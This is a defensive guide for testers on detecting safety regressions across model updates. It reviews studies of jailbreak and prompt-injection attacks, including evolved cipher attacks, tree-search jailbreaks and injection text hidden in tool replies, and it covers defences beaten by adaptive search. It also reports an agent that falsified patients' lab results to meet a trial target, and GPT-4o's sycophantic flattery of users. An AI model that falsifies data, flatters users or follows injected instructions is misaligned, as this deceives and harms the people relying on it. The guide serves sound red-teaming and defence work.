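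To test the filters separately from the model, she needs access to the model without them. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten attack methods on seven models, then checked the prompts and replies with six filters. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. One attack succeeded 99% of the time on Mistral 7B, a small open model, but OpenAI's moderation filter flagged all of its prompts. Loosening that filter would make the attack dangerous again. Another attack, which hides requests in computer code, succeeded 71% of the time on GPT-4o, and the same filter flagged only 10% of its prompts and 59% of the replies.

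These results may overstate how well the filters work, because most of the attacks were designed to beat a model rather than a filter. A filter can also score well by blocking nearly everything. Prompt Guard, which flagged almost every attack prompt, also flagged essentially all of the 417 harmless requests in the comparison set. The tester should therefore send harmless requests on sensitive subjects along with the attacks.

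The last check is to find attacks that work on the new version and try them on the old one. If the update only fixed weaknesses, these attacks should also work on the old version. If they don't, and the old attacks also fail on the new version, the two versions probably have different weaknesses, and neither is necessarily stronger. The table shows the pattern that each reason would tend to produce. Real results will be messier, since several reasons can apply at once.

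| Why the old attack fails | Reworded variants | Families kept out of training | Same attack, filters off | New attacks on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against that attack | Often work | Often work | Fails | Work |
| A filter that recognises it | May work | Often work | Works | Work |
| Dependence on old weights or format | Mostly fail | Vary | Fails | Mostly fail |
| Greater general robustness | Fail | Fail | Fails | Work |

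### Attacks replayed across four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, replayed attacks in both directions across four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. An evolutionary program wrote the attacks by combining 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with strategies such as role play and with various ciphers and spellings. It then altered and recombined the results over 200 rounds. It sorted the attacks into a grid of 288 cells by strategy, encoding and type of harm, and kept the highest-scoring attack in each cell.

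An attack counted as successful if Llama 3.1 8B, a small AI model, rated the reply as harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran the program three times against each generation, with different random seeds, and sent each finished collection to the other three generations.

| Generation | Parameters | Success of attacks evolved on it | Success of bare HarmBench requests | Non-refusals to attacks evolved on it |
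|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21.3% | 5.2% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19.0% | 5.2% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 33.7% | 11.3% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12.3% | 4.6% | 33.9% |

The attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were evolved on, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the others. Attacks evolved on Gemma 4 also did badly on earlier generations, and Google can't have trained Gemma 1 to resist attacks that a program found on Gemma 4 two years later. Targeted fixes therefore explain little of the pattern, and most of the attacks seem to have been specific to one generation.

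A tester who only replayed old attacks would have missed the most important result, Gemma 3's vulnerability to attacks evolved on it. Attacks from other generations succeeded on Gemma 3 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, about as often as on Gemma 1 (4.7% to 7.9%). Attacks evolved on Gemma 3 itself succeeded 33.7% of the time, the highest rate in the family.

The mix of harms also changed. The attack success rate fell from 83.3% on Gemma 3 to 1.9% on Gemma 4 for cybercrime requests, but only from 79.6% to 52.8% for misinformation requests. A test suite of mostly cybercrime attacks would have made Gemma 4 look almost fully repaired.

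#### Two comparisons that need care

Bare requests, with no jailbreak, succeeded more often than the borrowed attacks on the two newest generations. On Gemma 3 they succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with at most 6.7% for the borrowed attacks, and on Gemma 4 they succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with at most 2.8%.

But the two sets contain different mixes of prompts. The bare set has each of the 400 requests once. An evolved collection has at most one attack per cell, so it has as much room for rare types of harm as for common ones, and most of its requests are in some cipher or odd spelling. A fairer comparison would strip each evolved attack down to its request and send that to the same model.

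The home scores, those on the generation that the program attacked, are probably too high. The program kept attacks that the judge scored well, and the home success rate comes from those same scores, so it includes some attacks that scored well through luck or a mistake by the judge.

This effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 attacks each have a 10% chance of success on both the old version and the new one. A tester tries each attack once on the old version and keeps the 100 or so that work. When she replays those on the new version, only about 10 work, so the update seems to have fixed 90% of the weaknesses even though nothing has changed. If she also replayed them on the old version, about 10 would work there too, which would reveal the mistake.

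Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing each model's most effective prompts using half of its replies and scoring them on the other half. The models in the Gemma study ran at temperature zero, which makes a model give nearly the same reply every time, so splitting the replies would help less there, and mistakes by the judge are the bigger worry.

Mitra had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, check 46 top-scoring replies that the first judge had labelled harmful, and it also labelled 34 of them (74%) harmful. If the same share held for all home successes on Gemma 3, the home success rate would fall from 33.7% to about 25%, still far above the transfer rates. Selection therefore probably explains only part of the gap between home and transfer scores.

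#### What the revision changed

The first version of Mitra's paper, from June 2026, reported much more transfer because it counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success. By that measure, 44% to 46% of the attacks from other generations worked on Gemma 3, and 49% to 52% worked on Gemma 1. In November, Mitra revised the paper to require harmful content as well, and found that the old criterion had overstated home success by 2 to 3 times and transfer by 6 to 16 times.

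The error was probably larger for transfer because the program had selected for harmful replies only on the home generation. The other generations often went along with an attack but gave a harmless answer. Someone deciding what to do about an update would conclude from the June figures that about half of the old attacks still worked on Gemma 3, but from the November figures that only roughly one in eighteen did.

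The revised criterion also reconciles these results with the high agreement Chang and colleagues found between separately trained models. They counted non-refusals, which also carried over widely between Gemma generations. Their prompts were public jailbreaks not fitted to any of the models, and the models were the same size and had the same safety training.

The generations ranked the same after the revision, with Gemma 3 the most vulnerable and Gemma 4 the least, but two claims of statistical significance no longer held. With three runs per generation, even if every run of one generation scored higher than every run of another, the *p*-value would be 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Results also varied a lot between runs, from 9.7% to 30.6% on Gemma 2.

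The four models also differ in size, from 7 to 31 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 and 4 accept images as well as text, so the study can't separate the effect of a new generation from the effects of size or design.

The two judges agreed on 96.2% of refusals but only weakly on harm, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The audit included only six replies that the first judge had rated harmless, which tends to lower kappa. Even so, the rates for individual types of harm are rough. For example, the second judge confirmed only 5 of 10 successes on copyright.

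### A jailbreak that survived an update

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report an old attack that still worked on a newer model. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, for the safety research organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but a jailbreak shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked without modification. It succeeded 100% of the time in every area they tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and they estimated the effort at about 15 minutes. Two other attacks took longer, at 45 and 150 minutes, and succeeded 99.6% of the time.

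The difference between the attacks helps explain the contrast with Gemma. Mitra's program fitted its attacks to one model and kept the best in each cell, even if it was weak. The DeepSeek jailbreak was universal, which is also why people would share it. Testers should archive both kinds and report their results separately. If 199 of 200 stored attacks fail and the other is a universal jailbreak that works, the replay score is 0.5% even though the model has almost no protection.

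DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Pro on 13 August and commissioned an outside evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that DeepSeek did not help design the tests, run them or interpret the results. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports 36 evaluations, seven of them on resistance to attack. Concordia AI found the August version substantially safer than its April predecessor, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under adaptive jailbreaks.

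Additional guardrails improved the DeepSeek model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the type of risk. This helps people who use the model through a protected API, but anyone who downloads the weights can run it without the guardrails, and DeepSeek can't fix copies that people already have.

The evaluation's main results don't show whether the V3.2 jailbreak still works, because an adaptive attack is a different test. A model can become safer on average and still have an old vulnerability. Replaying that jailbreak on the August version would take minutes and is the obvious first step for the next tester.

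### What a low replay score supports

If the judge is reliable, a high replay score is strong evidence of a problem because it shows that the attacks work. A low score is evidence only that these attacks, as stored, rarely work on this deployed system.

Adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones on recent models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed templates almost never worked on either model, while the best adaptive method succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts.

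A low score also doesn't show that the new version is better than the old one. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a test of 14 models as payment agents, in which attackers tried to obtain transfers that the rules did not allow. Of 2,809 replayed attacks, ten worked in a single message, each on exactly one model. In longer conversations, 73 worked, none on more than five models. A company that switched models would probably escape a known attack, but it would gain no general protection. Results also depended on the system prompt. When it told the agent to comply, 13 attacks worked on 13 of the 14 models, so testers should keep the system prompt constant when comparing model versions.

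Suppose the bank from the earlier invented example moves its assistant to a new model version and adds a filter at the same time. The tester has 200 stored attacks, each of which worked once on the old system.

| Test | Attacks that work, of 200 |
|---|---:|
| Old system, original result | 200 |
| Old system, replayed | 120 |
| New system, replayed | 10 |
| New system with the filter off, replayed | 55 |
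| New system, bare requests | 6 |
| New system, one reworded variant of each attack | 34 |

The fair starting point is 120 successes, since the other 80 didn't happen again. The new model reduced the number from 120 to 55, and the filter reduced it further to 10. The stored jailbreaks now work barely more often than the bare requests. But rewording them more than triples the number that work, which suggests that part of the improvement is specific to the old text.

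She can tell the bank that the known attacks now rarely succeed and that much of this protection would disappear if someone turned off the filter.

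## Check whether the update weakened existing defences

So far the bank's tester has replayed attacks that worked on the old system, which can only show what the update fixed. To find a safety regression, she also needs attacks that the old system withstood, which testers have less reason to keep.

### How an update undoes a defence that nobody meant to touch

Any further training can change a model's refusals, because they depend on the same weights as everything else it does. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, after which it answered nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites later work in which harmless data weakened safety unevenly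 across types of harm. A model trained further on coding examples might therefore stop refusing harmful requests on one subject but still refuse them on others.

Developers also deliberately change which requests a model refuses. Users complain when a model won't answer harmless questions, such as those about household chemicals, so developers train it to refuse less. The model may then also start to answer harmful requests that resemble the harmless ones. With GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the focus of its safety training from the user's intent to the safety of the reply. A model trained this way may give a partial, harmless answer where its predecessor refused outright. A test that counts refusals will wrongly record this as a regression.

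The greater ability discussed earlier can also weaken defences, because attacks in ciphers or code may start to work. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, in *Jailbroken* (2023), called this "mismatched generalization", because the model has skills that its safety training doesn't cover. The problem extends beyond ciphers. *JailMeter* (2026), which tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, found that smaller models sometimes resisted better because they couldn't follow complicated jailbreaks.

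An output filter can become less effective after a model update even if the filter itself hasn't changed. Developers build these filters from examples of harmful replies by older models, so a filter may miss harmful content that the new model words differently. There is little published evidence on how often this happens, but *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 cited earlier, describes replies that could cause it. Nicola Franco read a sample of successful jailbreaks of the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal or an educational framing, then supplied the harmful content anyway. One declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things to recognise. A filter that had learned to treat an opening refusal as a sign of safety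 would let that reply through. Testers can check for this by running the filter on harmful replies from both model versions and comparing the share it catches from each.

### The same tests on 33 model versions

In the broadest comparison of this kind, Liu and colleagues tested ten versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 13 of Meta's Llama and ten of Alibaba's Qwen.

The jailbreak tests used questions that a model should refuse, asked first plainly and then with three automated jailbreak methods. GPTFuzz starts from jailbreak templates that people wrote and mutates them at random. PAIR uses one model to rewrite the jailbreak after each failure and another to judge the replies. TAP extends PAIR by growing a tree of candidate prompts and pruning the weak branches. GPT-4 judged the results. The table gives the share of attempts that each GPT version rejected, so higher is safer.

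| Version | Plain questions | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71.3% | 14.4% | 25.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100.0% | 56.2% | 36.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 97.5% | 25.0% | 23.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 53.7% | 20.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91.2% | 33.8% | 55.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85.0% | 53.7% | 68.1% | 78.7% |
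| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69.4% | 13.7% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 53.7% | 21.9% | 10.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68.1% | 45.6% | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 71.9% | 55.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% |

The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 lost much of the jailbreak resistance its predecessor had gained. Its rejection rate under GPTFuzz fell from 56.2% to 25.0%, but its rejection rate for plain harmful requests fell only from 100.0% to 97.5%. A test suite made up only of plain requests would have missed almost all of the regression. In April 2024, GPT-4's rejection rate similarly fell by 40 percentage points under GPTFuzz but by less than five under PAIR, so a suite with only one attack method could have missed the drop.

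GPT-4o improved against all three attack methods with each new version. But its first version rejected only 10.6% of PAIR attacks, compared with 63.4% for the last GPT-4 version.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how far each score fell under attack:

drop = (plain score − attacked score) / plain score

This ratio can mislead. The June 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 both refused 28.7% of TAP attacks, but the relative drop from their refusal rates on plain questions was about 60% for the first and 71% for the second. The second looks worse only because it refused more of the plain questions. Testers should report both refusal rates and treat the ratio as a supplement.

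#### Other abilities under attack

Two further tests measured whether adversarial text could make a model give wrong answers. One used five language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The researchers added misspellings, synonyms or irrelevant text to the instruction, the worked examples or the question. The other test asked the model to choose between a correct answer and a plausible false one in a dialogue, a factual question or a summary.

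The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the best in its family at resisting jailbreaks, was the worst at the sentiment task. It scored 0.189 even on clean text, where the other two versions scored 0.874 and 0.742. Guessing between two answers would score about 0.5, so the model had probably not become that bad at reading reviews. Liu and colleagues found that its answers often didn't follow the required format. They suspect that new safety systems contributed to the poor results, but couldn't check without access to the model's training.

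To test the idea on an open model, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2 on about 20,000 safety examples. This raised its rejection rate from 15.6% to 90.6% under TAP and from 31.2% to 81.2% on plain questions. Its sentiment score fell from 0.838 to 0.522, close to guessing. Of the other four tasks, scores fell on two and rose from almost zero on two. The experiment shows that safety training can do this kind of damage, but not that it did so in GPT-3.5. A sudden jump in jailbreak resistance is also a reason for suspicion, because a model that has stopped following instructions will fail to follow harmful ones too.

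Jailbreak resistance did not change steadily across Llama and Qwen versions. Among the smallest Llama models, a Llama 2 version resisted jailbreaks best, and a Llama 3 version did worst against GPTFuzz and TAP. The smallest Qwen models became more resistant, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 resisted attacks less well than its predecessors, even though it refused more questions asked without a jailbreak.

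#### Weekly checks

From 22 January 2024, Liu and colleagues repeated the language tasks every week on the aliases gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4. GPT-4's scores barely changed, but GPT-3.5's changed sharply once, in the week of 12 to 19 February, when OpenAI switched the alias to a newer snapshot. Clean scores fell on three of the five tasks and rose on one.

A weekly check can therefore detect a silent switch, even with tests unrelated to safety. But the researchers didn't have time to repeat the jailbreaks every week, so their results don't show whether jailbreak resistance also drifts between named releases.

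### What studies of newer models add

All the GPT versions in that study are now at least two years old, and models have improved since. *SoK* (2026), a review that also ran its own tests, reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models released since 2025 were much more robust, although some multi-turn attacks still succeeded more than half the time. *JailMeter* also found lower attack success rates on newer models, most clearly when comparing models from the same family.

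The trend over several years doesn't reliably predict the effect of any one update. Mitra found that Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 prompts, half of them with images, to four models and later to their successors, and people rated the replies for harm. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused less often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attacks on them succeeded more often. The newer Pixtral and Qwen models improved slightly. The paper gives conflicting figures for the size of these changes, so only their directions are usable.

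Fewer refusals and weaker defences are different problems, and Franco's results separate them. The attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 used the same 7,826 harmful requests and the same five AI judges. Across two methods, the success rate rose from 2.72% to 8.19%. Fable 5.1 also answered more of the attack prompts, 76.4% compared with 56.1%, so the comparison needs to allow for that:

| Attack method | Fable 5, all attempts | Fable 5.1, all attempts | Fable 5, answered only | Fable 5.1, answered only |
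|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TAP (tree search) | 5.0% | 8.8% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One persuasive rewording | 0.4% | 7.6% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Much of the difference under tree search disappears without the unanswered prompts, but the difference under persuasion remains, which suggests that Fable 5.1 is weaker against persuasion. In the same update, tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco used different attacker models against the two versions, so the directions of these changes are more reliable than their sizes.

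A model can also become less safe in ways that no jailbreak suite would detect. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested agents without an attacker, giving them ordinary work with targets they could not meet honestly. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. The researchers also compared models with their predecessors in nine families and found that such violations became less common in five families and more common in four.

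### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its tests, then withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

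A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what the company thinks went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a training reward for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Nobody had set out to change that defence, and testing each change separately did not expose the problem.

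The release tests missed the update's sycophancy partly because OpenAI had no test for it, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and these users had done nothing wrong. The update also did well in automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Their approval should have carried little weight, since people tend to like flattery.

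Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the good numbers and launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says that behaviour problems can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement rather than a score.

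This case shows why testers should test the finished combination of changes as well as each change. When an experienced colleague says that a new version feels wrong, testers should also ask for examples and turn them into a test early enough for the result to affect the launch decision.

### Build a regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that the tester runs on every update. To add a confirmed attack, she stores the full input, including any earlier turns, images or documents, with the system prompt and settings. She also records the type of harm, the number of attempts and what counts as success. For an agent, she also saves a copy of the starting environment, so that every version begins with the same inbox or files. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, the test should pass on every later version. If the test fails again, the defence has regressed.

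She should also add attacks that the old version withstood. OpenAI built its current tests for disallowed content from difficult cases that its models at the time handled badly. This makes the tests good for measuring progress, but it favours the new version in a comparison. The tests also contain few of the cases that the old models handled well, which is where a regression would appear.

As in a replay test, testers should pair each group of attacks with harmless requests on the same subjects and in similar wording. The bank's tester might pair an attempt to extract someone's account details with a customer's question about how to view her own. The harmless requests should also include ordinary tasks with a strict answer format, which would have exposed the problem in GPT-3.5.

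#### Report each type of harm separately

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a separate test objective for each type of risk, from privacy leaks to behaviour that shifts after an update. The table uses invented results for the bank to show why a single average isn't enough. It counts successful attacks on each version, except in the last row, which counts refused harmless requests.

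| Type of test | Number of tests | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Help with fraud | 100 | 12 | 5 |
| Abuse and hate | 150 | 18 | 6 |
| Reckless financial advice | 100 | 9 | 5 |
| Leaked account details | 50 | 1 | 6 |
| All attacks | 400 | 40 (10.0%) | 22 (5.5%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 200 | 8 | 9 |

The overall success rate almost halves, and the model has not become noticeably more reluctant to help. But leaks, probably the most serious harm for a bank, rise from 2% to 12%. This rise has little effect on the overall rate because only an eighth of the tests are for leaks.

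A real update shows the same pattern in a milder form. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) scores models on eight types of disallowed content without the filters used in deployment. The simple average is 93.1% for GPT-5.5, 93.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.8% for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. But on gore, as OpenAI points out, the score falls from 80.0% to 70.8% for Sol and 60.0% for Terra. The gore scores are all multiples of 1/65, so the set probably has about 65 prompts. If so, Sol failed only six more prompts than GPT-5.5, which could be chance, while Terra failed twice as many as GPT-5.5.

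A small drop in a high score can also mean a large rise in failures. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's prompt-injection score fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 96.3% for GPT-5.5. The failure rate therefore rose roughly eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. He also argues that 99.8% is too high for a realistic test.

Whether an update appears to have weakened a model's defences also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the new models as about as safe overall as their predecessors. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant on every measure in the main set of tests, but slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* found a similar problem in three families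 of code-writing models, where comparing only the first and newest versions would have missed a decline in between. Testers should therefore compare an update with both the version it replaces and the best earlier result in each category.

#### Set the blocking threshold before seeing the results

Before the test, someone with the authority to delay the launch should write down which results will block it. In the invented example, the bank had decided to block any update if more than two of the 50 leak tests produced a leak. Six did, so the update waits. Without that threshold, somebody keen to launch could point to the better average. The tester should repeat the leak tests, because even if nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap this wide in about one comparison in nine. But each of the six is a working attack even if the gap is due to chance.

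A threshold of zero successful attacks is usually impractical. Suppose the suite has 500 attacks and each has a 1% chance of working on any version. About five will succeed in a typical run, so a rule that blocks an update if any attack succeeds would stop more than 99% of updates, including harmless ones. A threshold of zero suits a short list of severe harms. For the rest, the tester can run the suite several times on the old version, measure how much the scores vary, and set each threshold to allow for that variation.

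#### Keep part of the suite secret

The people who train the model should see only part of the suite. If they see all of it, they may train on the tests, even by accident, and the scores will rise without the model becoming safer. Public tests carry this risk for every developer. *SoK* reports two extra experiments that checked whether newer models scored well because HarmBench was in their training data.

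The tester should split the suite into open and secret parts by attack family rather than at random. A random split would put near-copies of the same attack in both parts, so training on the open part would raise scores on the secret part too. If scores on the open part keep rising with each update but scores on the secret part don't, the developers are probably fitting the model to the open tests.

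When the updated model fails a secret test, the developers need to know enough to fix the weakness. The tester can first give them the type of harm and a general description of the attack. If they need the exact prompt, she moves it to the open part of the test set and writes a new secret one to replace it.

#### Replace tests that no longer tell versions apart

Test suites become less informative as models improve. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI's recent models scored almost perfectly on its older set of disallowed requests, and OpenAI said the set no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. The tester can run such tests less often but should keep them, because a sudden failure on an easy test would be a serious warning. She then adds harder tests in the same category and runs them on both the old and new versions, so that the next update has a baseline.

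Realistic conversations are a useful supplement to attacks. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who had allowed this use of their data, and had the new model rewrite the last reply. The predicted rate of disallowed content was about the same overall. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%, while disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Either change might be noise, because OpenAI used a lenient significance test and didn't correct for the number of categories. The method can still find regressions that affect ordinary users, such as the one in the GPT-4o update, if the judge is instructed to check for them.

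## Attack the new version afresh

Every test so far has used existing attacks or methods of attack. A real attacker can study the new version and look for weaknesses specific to it, so the tester has to do the same after the replays. This is usually the most expensive part of testing an update, and it can reverse the conclusion drawn from the replays.

### The US government's hijacking test

In January 2025 CAISI published a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that newer ones have since replaced. The upgraded model resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was among the best performers on AgentDojo. A team that only replayed old attacks would have reported a clear improvement.

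CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random part of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment and held back the rest for the final measurement. Without that split, they could have fitted an attack to the details of a few tasks and mistaken its success for evidence of a general weakness. On the held-out tasks, the strongest old attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%.

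These figures compare the best attack of each kind, so a typical new attack probably did worse than 81%. This is still the right comparison for a defender, because an attacker will also use the best attack available.

The team then tried the new attacks in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking environments, where they also succeeded. CAISI concluded that attackers may not need detailed knowledge of an agent's environment. Testers can also develop attacks in one environment that is easy to run and expect some of them to work elsewhere on the same model.

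Finally, CAISI repeated five malicious tasks 25 times each, which produced the rise from 57% to 80% mentioned earlier. That is a small rise for so many attempts. Even an attack with a 10% chance of working each time would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, so the remaining failures must come largely from cases where the attack almost never works. In those cases, a tester would do better to look for a different attack than to repeat the same one another 25 times.

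CAISI's technical staff also spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios, adding malicious tasks and making the tests run in parallel. They published the improved framework, so other teams can skip some of this work.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

The newest comparable result comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which starts from a situation much like CAISI's. Attacks carried over from a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, so prompt injection could look solved.

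To check this, they built 100 new scenarios. In one, an agent books a tutoring session, and hidden text in the booking system's reply is meant to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. The attacks' goals are deliberately harmless, so a model can't pass just by recognising a dangerous action. An attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the intended tool with almost exactly the intended details.

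Sixteen copies of an AI agent, working in eight pairs, searched for a successful attack on each scenario. They shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. The table shows how often they succeeded when all sixteen ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker.

| Model under attack | Scenarios broken within 150 tries | Scenarios broken within 320 tries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
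| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini has improved much from version to version, but the newest model still failed in a third of the scenarios. The choice of attacker mattered as much as the target. As the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke Argon in at most about 1% of scenarios within 150 tries, so a team using it would have reported that Argon was nearly immune.

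The figures overstate the danger to users, because the researchers had switched off the defences outside the Gemini models and because a model may resist harmful goals better than harmless ones. When they attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, using AgentDojo's malicious tasks, they succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. The attacker, tasks and budget also differed from the main experiment, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the defences.

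OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show the same pattern, with lower success rates. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) replayed injections that people had written for a 2025 competition, and none of them worked. New attacks on the same scenarios, generated by a model called GPT-Red, still succeeded, though less than 4% of the time. But GPT-Red had also supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so this low rate is weaker evidence of robustness than a low rate against an unfamiliar attacker would be.

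### Twelve published defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues made the same comparison for defences. They chose twelve, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat each one.

Three of the defences depend on the wording of the prompt: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO, which searches for a protective system prompt. Three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

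Training on known attacks gave almost no protection against new ones. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, and an automated search raised it to 96%. Attacks on Circuit Breakers and StruQ worked every time, and those on RPO worked at least 96% of the time. With Data Sentinel in place, the attacker could switch the model to a different task about as easily as without it.

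For seven of the defences, the researchers tried a fixed attack and the automated search on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios. (They left out a few scenarios for Protect AI, which made some of the attacker's goals impossible.)

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
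| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns show a problem that any tester of a new model may meet. The fixed attack never worked, even with no defence, so it could not show whether any of the seven defences helped. The search could, and its results suggest that Spotlighting and PIGuard gave this model some protection and that Protect AI gave it none. However, PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

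#### Did the attackers have too many advantages?

Few real attackers have all the advantages available in the study. The search could make up to 800 tries per scenario and, when attacking a filter, had access to the filter's confidence score. The attacker models trained for the study had no safety training, and they received the methods section of the paper that described each defence.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues for assuming realistic limits on attackers in a related field, where they copy a model by training another on its answers. Money, usage quotas, rate limits and monitoring all restrict how many queries an attacker can send, so the paper defines attackers by that number and by what they can see through the provider's interface. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. If a bank locks an account after 20 suspicious messages, a test that allows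 800 attempts doesn't account for that defence.

Nasr and colleagues answer that security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that attackers are well informed and well equipped. Those researchers would not call a defence secure if an attacker could break it in a day with a rented cluster of processors.

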